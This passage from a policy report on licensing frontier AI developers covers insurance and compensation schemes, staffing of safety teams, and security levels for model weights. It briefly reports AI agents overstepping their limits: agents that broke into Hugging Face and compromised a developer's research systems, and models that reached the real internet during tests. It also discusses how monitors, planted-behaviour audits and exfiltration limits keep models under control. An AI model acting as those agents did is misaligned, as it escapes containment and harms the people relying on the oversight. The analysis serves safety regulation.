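Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most insurers instead base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. In their questionnaires, insurers ask whether a company encrypts its data, but not how well. Many attacks go unreported, and attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

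Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and companies have reasons to hide their failures. They would rather have the government require audits, tests and incident reports.

Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult but thinks insurers could still help. Even a crude premium makes a company pay more as it grows, which discourages reckless expansion. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. He thinks insurers are most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, since customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk, according to his post for the Institute for Law & AI. His employer could profit from the kind of mandate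 he recommends, though he discloses the job and says the company didn't fund the research.

Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and would cover only catastrophes. Each developer would need roughly $2 billion or more of insurance, without the usual exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a strong financial rating. It couldn't be a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive wouldn't challenge the parent's judgment. Trout objects to a minimum asset rule for the same reason.

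He expects the ordinary insurance market to offer well under $2 billion of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of that amount, but that little would be available much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly.

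A single insurer with perhaps eight clients could examine each one far more closely than a cyber insurer with thousands, and a mutual could borrow its members' engineers. This answers Schwarcz and Wolff's point about expertise well. But $2 billion is too little to make the insurer demand expensive precautions. In the running example, halving the risk would save the insurer only $10 million a year in expected claims, so it would hardly insist that the developer spend $600 million. It might insist on cheap protections that companies neglect, which would still be worth having.

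However, insurers are currently moving away from covering AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July 2026 that they seemed to be preparing to exclude it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked whether they were still covered. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the government should help build a market for AI insurance. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they suggest that few insurers would want to cover the much larger risks of the companies that develop it.

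Sellers reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $200 billion accident would use up about 18% of it.

### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

American nuclear plants have had a compulsory compensation scheme since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

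| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance at the site of the accident | $0.5 billion |
| 95 reactors × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on the reactors' payments | $0.75 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Most of this money is a promise by reactor owners to pay after an accident, which spares them the cost of leaving $15 billion idle. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that they have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

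The scheme worked well in the one serious test it has had. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the insurance layer. No accident has required payments from other plants' owners, so nobody knows how readily they would pay.

In return, the law caps the industry's liability at the size of the pool. Critics call this a subsidy, and in this report's terms it makes plant owners judgment-proof by law. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay more.

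A frontier AI pool would have far fewer members. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the $15 billion from reactor owners, and $40 billion each to cover the $200 billion accident. Insurance would also cost much more. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy, or 0.2% of the coverage, while Trout expects 6 to 10% for AI.

### Making competitors share the bill

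Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever an AI developer can't. In the example, the developer would pay its $50 billion and its competitors would pay the other $150 billion. Each competitor's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

The plan gives competitors a reason to watch one another. Halving the risk would save them $750 million a year in expected payments, so they would gain by pressing the developer to take the $600 million precaution, or even paying for it themselves. In theory, this solves the original problem without anyone setting money aside. Friedman suggests developers could agree on shared audits and safety research, with an explicit exemption from antitrust law.

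In practice, competitors would have to know about the precaution, but developers guard their methods closely. Friedman's formula also rewards companies for being small rather than careful. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share, much as a company with excellent security often pays an ordinary premium for cyber insurance.

The payments could also ruin careful companies. If the four competitors had $50 billion each, a $150 billion bill would take three-quarters of their combined assets and leave them with far less money to guard dangerous models. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for reactors, would prevent that, but victims would have to wait for compensation. A newcomer might also struggle to find investors if a rival's accident could bankrupt it.

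Friedman prefers to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has spent all its own money, so that it can't take risks with theirs. He admits that this could destroy a company that was needed to fix the problem. The law could instead make competitors pay sooner and treat their payments as a loan.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes, and suggests that regulators could make them a condition of a license. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them interest every year. If a defined disaster occurred, the money would go toward the damages and the investors would lose it.

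Victims would benefit because the money already exists and is protected from the developer's bankruptcy. But there wouldn't be much of it. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% a year and would demand a return of 10 to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support only $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most a quarter of 1% of the cost of a $200 billion accident. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

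The interest rate would also depend on an independent index of each developer's safety. If a developer cut its expected loss from 2% to 1% and its rate fell from 12% to 6%, it would save $30 million a year on $500 million of bonds. That might pay for better testing, but not for a precaution costing hundreds of millions.

A drafter would also have to define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources, allows faster payment but may not match the harm that people suffer. Investors worry that a disaster large enough to wipe out the bonds would probably bring down AI shares on the same day.

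### A reserve for an orderly shutdown

A shutdown reserve needs much less money and has a clearer purpose, which is to keep a failed developer's model weights protected. The staff who know how to guard the weights may leave as soon as their pay stops. At the earlier estimate of $50 million a year for staff, premises and compliance, two years of protection would cost about $100 million. A frontier developer can afford that, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's payroll.

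Nuclear regulation also has a precedent for a financial requirement. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that reactor owners might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites. It now requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and decontaminate a damaged reactor.

An AI developer should put the reserve in a trust that its creditors can't reach. The license should prohibit any transfer of the weights without the regulator's approval, because a bankruptcy trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. If no qualified buyer appears by a deadline, the regulator could order the company to delete the weights. Creditors would object, so they need to know about this rule before they lend.

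### Tying capital to a model's risk

A 2026 proposal would adapt banks' risk weights to AI, requiring developers to hold more capital against more dangerous models. The requirement would be 1 to 3% of the model's revenue for a narrow model with mostly verified outputs, 5 to 10% for an audited general model, and 20 to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could verify.

The incentive could be substantial. A developer earning $40 billion a year would have to hold $12 billion in capital at a 30% requirement and $4 billion at 10%. If holding capital costs 6% a year, moving to the lower category would save it $480 million annually. That's close to the precaution's $600 million price and much more than the bonds would offer.

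Revenue is the wrong base, however, because a model that a company is still training or uses only internally earns nothing. The company would not have to hold any capital for it, even if the model was dangerous and someone could steal it. Spending on development would be a better measure. The proposal also depends partly on formal proofs about a model's outputs, which work for computer code and mathematics, but nobody can yet formally define a harmless answer to an arbitrary question. Every frontier model might therefore end up in the top category, which would remove the incentive to improve.

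Someone would have to set the weights. Developers know their models best, but banking shows the danger of letting them do it. International standards have let large banks estimate some of their own risk weights, and Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' estimates understated how often borrowers defaulted. The latest standards limit how far a bank's own estimates can reduce its capital requirement. Private rating agencies aren't obviously better, since before 2008 they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while collecting fees from the sellers.

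AI Frontiers suggests building its safety index from the work of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They could judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, but converting that judgment into a percentage would be harder. Bank regulators can check a weight against thousands of loan defaults, while AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes. Setting a weight at 30% instead of 20% would be a political choice, and the regulator should make it openly instead of leaving it to a contractor.

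The regulator could start with a few surcharges based on facts it can verify. A developer might owe more if evaluators found a dangerous capability, or if it missed a deadline for fixing a security flaw or refused an evaluator access. These surcharges would be crude, but the developer would know exactly how to remove each one.

### What the drafter has to decide

The law should set separate sums for separate purposes, because no single amount can serve them all. The size of the shutdown reserve can come from a costed plan that the developer updates every year. For compensation, $2 billion per developer is a reasonable opening figure, if only because a mutual might be able to provide it. A larger pool of promised payments could back this up. None of these sums would give owners enough at stake to make the more expensive precautions worthwhile for them, so rules should require those precautions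 directly.

Money also can't make up for the worst outcomes. US transportation officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, about 15,000 deaths would equal the $200 billion accident, and a million deaths would cost $13 trillion. No fund could pay that much, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working courts or banks to distribute the money. Drafters worried about such outcomes mainly need rules that prevent them.

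A financial requirement also has to define what counts as capital. For the first layer, the nuclear statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, accepts private insurance, contractual indemnities, self-insurance or other proof that the owner can pay. An AI law should be stricter. It should count cash, Treasury bills and guarantees from unrelated banks if lenders have no claim on them, but not model weights, the company's own shares, cloud credits or chips that secure a loan. A parent company's wealth should count only if the parent signs a guarantee that victims can enforce.

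The law must also specify when the money becomes available. For the shutdown reserve, the trigger could be a bankruptcy filing, the loss of the license, or a fall in cash below six months of expenses. The cash trigger matters most, because a company's security staff may already have left by the time it files for bankruptcy. Victims need to be paid faster than a lawsuit allows. In the American tort system, they also received only 42% of what defendants paid out, according to a survey cited by Shavell, and lawyers took much of the rest. An administrator could make early payments for medical care and housing, as insurers did at Three Mile Island, and leave the courts to decide who was to blame.

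Finally, the money may not cover every claim. In the nuclear scheme, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among claims before payouts can exceed 15% of the pool. An AI law could decide in advance that injured people come before businesses with lost profits. The law should also specify what happens to the developer's license. Suspending it outright would cut off the revenue the developer needs to pay victims. Instead, the regulator might stop new training and releases but let the developer keep serving existing customers if its current models are safe enough. The developer would have a fixed period, perhaps a year, to refill the fund. The government would probably pay any remaining claims, and it could charge developers a yearly fee for this protection while they can still afford one.

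## Setting staffing and qualification requirements

A license would have to require some precautions directly, and most of these need people to carry them out. Someone has to test each model, watch for misuse overnight and tell the chief executive when a release must wait. A law can describe those people in four ways.

| Form of requirement | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Forty full-time safety staff | Whether they have the right skills, or time to use them |
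| Share of budget or compute | A fifth of computing power for safety research | Whether the money goes to the tests that matter |
| Named posts with stated powers | A risk officer who can stop a release | Whether the officer has enough staff to know when to stop one |
| Staffing derived from tasks | Enough people to finish every required test on time | Tasks that nobody thought to list |

A license can combine these methods. Deriving staffing requirements from tasks takes the most work but is the easiest to defend, because the developer and the regulator can argue about each task instead of a round number.

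### Headcounts and spending pledges

A headcount rule should count hours instead of job titles. A researcher who spends half the week improving a product would count as half a person. The rule also has to allow for people leaving. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. A developer that loses so many staff might need months to replace them, so the law should set a deadline and restrict new releases in the meantime.

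Unlike a fixed headcount, a required share of spending grows with the company. The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science by Yoshua Bengio and 24 other researchers. The paper urges large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For a developer with a yearly AI budget of $20 billion, that would be about $6.7 billion, enough to employ about 13,000 people at $500,000 each. The proposal makes more sense as a research priority than as a license condition.

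OpenAI had made a narrower pledge in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible, called Superalignment, never received anything close to that and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

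Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only what the company had in 2023. OpenAI later put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be about 2% of its 2025 capacity. A law that set a percentage would have to apply it to current computing power and require the developer to report how much the safety team actually used each quarter.

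It would also have to define safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could count the whole cost as either safety research or product development. The share of compute used for safety is a particularly poor measure of total effort. Anthropic published figures on its own allocation in September 2026 but cautioned that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A developer with fifty excellent safety researchers might use less compute for safety than one with five researchers running a wasteful experiment.

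### Does safety staffing affect conduct?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing safety staffing with conduct across AI developers. The companies don't release comparable staff numbers, so the public evidence consists mostly of resignations and reorganizations. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the state of the world. The same month OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people and moved them to other work.

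Staff departures and team closures are hard to interpret. People leave for better offers as well as in protest, and resignations get more attention than replacement hires. A company that closes a team may also give its work to a larger one. The 2024 departures from OpenAI are more informative because Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products, though this is one former manager's view of one company.

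Better data might not settle the question soon. With eight developers, a correlation between staffing and conduct would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, which would mean that staffing explained about half of the variation in their conduct. Existing safety ratings would be a poor measure of conduct because many award points for governance and would partly count the same thing twice.

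Developers can also add staff in response to an accident rather than to prevent one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a response that included wider monitoring and a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. A researcher comparing developers at the end of the year might therefore find the most monitoring at the company that had just had an accident.

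The argument for a staffing requirement is that some work can't happen without people to do it. This supports requiring staff for particular work much better than it supports requiring a large safety department.

### Working out how many people the tasks need

Suppose a developer releases six models a year and tests each one for five kinds of danger. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that tested separately for biological and nuclear weapons would have five. If each test takes 60 person-days, the yearly total is:

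6 × 5 × 60 = 1,800 person-days

A full-time employee has about 220 working days after holidays, illness and training. Dividing 1,800 by 220 gives 8.2, so the developer needs about eight evaluators.

A monitoring desk, where staff respond to signs of misuse or of a misbehaving AI agent, needs people on duty around the clock, as a reactor's control room does. One person works about 1,750 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each seat requires five people.

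The estimate of 60 person-days is the weak point because the developer would supply it. If cybersecurity tests took 120 instead of 60, the developer would need another 360 person-days a year, or between one and two more people. The regulator could check the estimate against time records from the developer's last few models and ask outside evaluators how long similar work takes them. A developer might also leave a task off the list, so the license should name the basic ones, such as testing, monitoring, investigating incidents and answering reports from outsiders, and let the developer add others.

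### What the EU Code requires of evaluation teams

The EU Code has the most detailed provisions on the people who test frontier models. Developers have a strong reason to sign it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the code complies with the AI Act.

An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger it is testing for. The Code offers three indications that someone is qualified:

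- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and peer-reviewed, or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new

These three criteria are sensible but loose. Three years in a virology laboratory would count toward the qualifications of a team evaluating biological weapons risks even if the person had never used a language model, which is why the Code's standard applies to the team as a whole. None of the criteria shows that a person is good at finding dangers that a developer would prefer not to find.

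The provisions on resources are more useful. Teams must get adequate access to the model, including a version without the usual refusals if one exists. They must have enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is. They also need time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for an earlier model.

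Under the time standard, each test needs three people to finish 60 person-days of work in 20 business days. Five tests at once need fifteen people, almost twice the eight that the yearly total suggested. The developer can't easily move people between tests, since a specialist in computer intrusion can't judge advice on growing a virus. With six models a year, each of the fifteen would spend about 120 days on required tests, leaving roughly 100 to design better ones. A developer could manage with fewer people by staggering the tests or hiring outsiders, but a license based on the yearly average would leave it short of staff whenever a model was ready to test.

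The Code requires "adequate staffing" but sets no minimum number of staff. A developer that hires independent evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that their staffing is adequate, even though an evaluator that wants repeat business has little reason to admit that it is understaffed.

Developers must generally use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own. They may proceed without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search early, for instance through a 20-business-day public call, and find nobody suitable. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of experts, though a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. METR (2025) has published a free template for developers' safety frameworks, with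 sections on qualified teams and adequate resources, so companies don't have to draft these commitments from scratch.

### Can a regulator test qualifications?

Reactor operators must pass an exam because the industry agrees on what an operator should know. There is no such agreement in AI safety. Software engineering also lacked agreement, and its experience with licensing was discouraging.

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998 (Hadley, 2022, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*). The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Supporters such as the computer scientist David Parnas thought people who wrote software for dangerous machines should meet the same kind of standard as other engineers. A national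 exam did not begin until 2013, and the organization that ran it ended it in April 2019, after 81 people had taken it across five sittings.

Hadley says few people took the examination because of limited interest outside Texas, wide exemptions within it and weak enforcement, and sees little promise in licensing AI developers individually. But a frontier license could make an examination compulsory. The original objection is more serious, because if experts don't agree on what makes software safe, an examination will test whatever is easy to write questions about. Methods for testing frontier models also change faster than software engineering did in the 1990s, so a written examination might be out of date before the first results were released.

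A practical examination would be harder to prepare but more informative. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed how one might work in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, did not.

A regulator could test a developer's own team in the same way. It might train a model to conceal some skill at computer intrusion, mix it with harmless models and see whether the team identified it within 20 business days. This would test how the team performs with the tools and time it actually has, which is closer to what the public needs to know than any individual's score. The regulator would have to build a new model for each round because the answer would leak. A team that finds a planted flaw might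 also still miss one that arose by accident.

Some individual jobs have good examinations. Penetration testers can earn a widely recognized certificate by breaking into a set of computers within about 24 hours and writing a report. A drafter could require existing certificates for such jobs and use the team exercise to assess evaluators.

### Vetting a few managers

A regulator could approve about five managers at each developer rather than certify every safety employee, which would involve hundreds of people across the industry. The five would be the chief executive, the heads of research and security, the risk officer and whoever runs incident response. The regulator would interview them, check how they had handled earlier warnings, and hold them to written responsibilities, as Britain does with senior bankers.

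An honest and experienced manager may still have a weak team. The license could require each manager to certify once a year that the people in their area are competent, and to give reasons. The regulator could then hold the manager responsible if the reasons were false. Vetting managers also avoids a problem with individual licenses, which could punish one employee for harms that Hadley and others see as rarely one person's work. A junior evaluator who lost a license over a test that the company cut short would be taking the blame for someone else's decision.

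The EU Code takes a similar approach without the vetting. Under one arrangement it presumes sufficient, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not be in charge of research or product development. A board committee oversees both, and an audit function checks the system and reports to the board. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

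Separating the risk officer from the product side removes one conflict of interest, but the officer's pay can create another. Senior staff at AI developers often receive much of their pay in shares, so an officer who delays an important model may reduce their own wealth. The license could require the officer to be paid mostly in cash, or in shares that they can't sell for several years.

### What it takes to stop a release

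Few developers let a safety officer make the final decision on a release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared how companies make these decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Before Anthropic proceeds, decisions go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Google DeepMind's policy relied on internal safety councils.

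METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveyed the policies of twelve developers. All twelve covered accountability in some form, but only nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and only eight included conditions for halting its development.

European medicines law provides a stronger model. A drug manufacturer must employ a "qualified person" with a prescribed education and practical experience, who has to certify each batch before it goes on sale. If that person is unconvinced, the company has to wait. But the qualified person checks each batch against an approved specification, while an AI safety officer would have no specification for a harmless model and would rely much more on personal judgment.

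Giving the officer an absolute veto over releases would probably be a mistake. An officer gets blamed for a disaster but not for a useful product that arrives six months late, and so might refuse too often. A better rule would require the officer's signature for every release unless a board committee overrules the officer in writing and sends its reasons to the regulator before the release. Having to sign that document would make directors think carefully before overruling the officer.

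The officer also needs power over training and over the company's own use of its models, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. In one group of training workloads, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. The company may be right to move chips to safer work, but an officer who can halt only one model should know where that model's computing power goes next.

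The company should need the board's approval to dismiss the officer and should have to notify the regulator, so that it can't quietly get rid of someone inconvenient. A deputy with the same powers should be on call at all times and take over if the post falls vacant. Silicon Valley Bank spent a long time searching for a risk officer. Similarly, OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for someone to lead its work on catastrophic risks after earlier leaders had left or changed jobs.

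### When agents do part of the work

These calculations assume that people do the work, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

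A success rate of 46% doesn't cut the staff needed by 46%, because someone has to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task from the beginning. The average human time is then:

0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours

The saving is about 30%, which reduces the number of evaluators needed from eight to about six. If checking took more than about 83 minutes, the agent would save no time. The result also depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

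| Agents' success rate | Human hours per three-hour task | Evaluators needed instead of 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The table assumes that the checker catches every failure. This is dangerous in safety testing, where the worst failure is a convincing but false report that a model is harmless. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgment. Yet they valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A law that required sixty people would prevent a developer from making a trade that its own staff might consider good for safety.

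Monitoring has already changed more than testing. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of the most serious, according to IT之家. At an hour each, reviewing those 50 takes one or two people. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take about 500. A rule requiring enough staff to read every flagged transcript would be far too expensive. Compliance with a rule requiring only one or two reviewers would be almost no evidence that the monitoring works, because that depends on whether the software picks the right 50 transcripts for review.

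A regulator could plant transcripts of dangerous behavior and count how many reach a reviewer. Reading a random sample would be a much weaker test. If reviewers read 300 of 100,000 flagged transcripts at random and found nothing serious, up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 could still be serious, at 95% confidence.

### What could replace a headcount

Developers have suggested some measures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people can oversee and interrupt agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The oversight measures would be the most useful for setting license conditions. A regulator could set a minimum share of agent activity that monitors must cover and a maximum time for a person to respond to a serious alert, and both limits would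 still be meaningful if the number of agents doubled.

Published figures alone would not be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative in studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic understandably wanted to keep the information from competitors, but a regulator would need to see it.

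Another possibility is to make the developer justify its staffing in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The documentation could include a staffing analysis listing each safety task, the hours it takes, the part that agents do, and the tests showing that they do it well. The developer would update the analysis whenever it gave agents a new task. This resembles the newer approach to reactor crews and, like it, deals poorly with unforeseen emergencies.

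The law should still require a small fixed minimum number of people, because agents may be unavailable when the company needs them. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. A safety team that depended on those agents would have had to work without their help or rely on agents under suspicion. Using a different company's model would reduce the problem, but two models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

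A reasonable minimum might be two monitoring seats staffed at all hours, which takes ten people, two qualified evaluators for each of five dangers, and a risk officer with two deputies. That comes to 23 people. Without AI agents, the ten evaluators would need 30 business days to test a model instead of 20, which would delay its release.

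## Setting requirements for facilities and security

Qualified staff can't keep a dangerous model under control if their test environment has an internet connection that nobody knows about. They also can't protect the model's weights if an old copy sits on a neglected server. A license could set conditions for four kinds of facility:

- the data centers where a developer trains and runs its models
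- the systems that store model weights
- isolated environments, called sandboxes, for tests in which a model might do something dangerous
- the systems that staff use to monitor models in use and shut them down

Securing data centers and stored model weights mainly keeps attackers out, while sandboxes and monitoring mainly keep models contained. A developer can do one well and neglect the other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this push, especially those run by outside companies, and that several of its models had reached the real internet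 during such tests.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
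| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. They estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Protection against a method generally starts at the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly use that method. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states, so only levels 4 and 5 require protection against them.

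The levels are useful for writing a license because they tie security to a threat that officials can discuss. But meeting a level doesn't guarantee a particular chance of stopping an attacker. An attack with a 10% chance of working has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The experts disagreed most about what state attackers can do, so the boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less certain than the boundaries between lower levels.

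The 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. A later RAND report defines five matching levels for protecting research insights. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A locked data center does little to stop an engineer from describing a training method to a new employer.

### What the highest level would take

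*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on level 5. A nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers published the first draft in March 2026. Under the draft, developers would keep their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection, in buildings based on American standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would keep the weights in still more restricted enclaves that run only approved code. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings and hardware because companies can't add them at short notice.

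The draft would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives the security staff time to notice. But serving a million people at once, at 100 tokens a second each and about four bytes a token, takes 400 megabytes a second, and at that speed someone could copy out the weights in 83 minutes. The limit therefore works much better for a model that a developer uses only for its own research, which is the main use the task force has in mind.

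Level 5 would be a poor condition for a license today because companies probably can't reach it alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can catch a determined state's agents. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues conclude in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that no company can handle state threats alone. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the necessary hardware, software, vetting and buildings. A license could require level 3 now, a dated plan for level 4, and early work on the parts of level 5 that take years to build. It should also depart from the task force's draft, which lets a company's own security chief or site manager accredit the building.

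### What developers claim, and who has checked

Developers mostly describe their security in their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its "ASL-3" security standard. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, so it was roughly comparable to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, but these recommendations aren't evidence that the company meets those levels.

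In accounts of their work in 2026, the companies list security measures but not the level of security those measures reach. Anthropic's list includes making internal services verify each other's identity and using its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and further controls on access to weights. These changes are sensible, but a regulator can't tell from these lists which attackers they would stop.

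Outsiders have checked parts of this. Auditors have certified how both companies manage security in general, but the certifications don't establish that either company could resist an attack by a state. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings about the July incident. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated how the agents behaved, but Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks.

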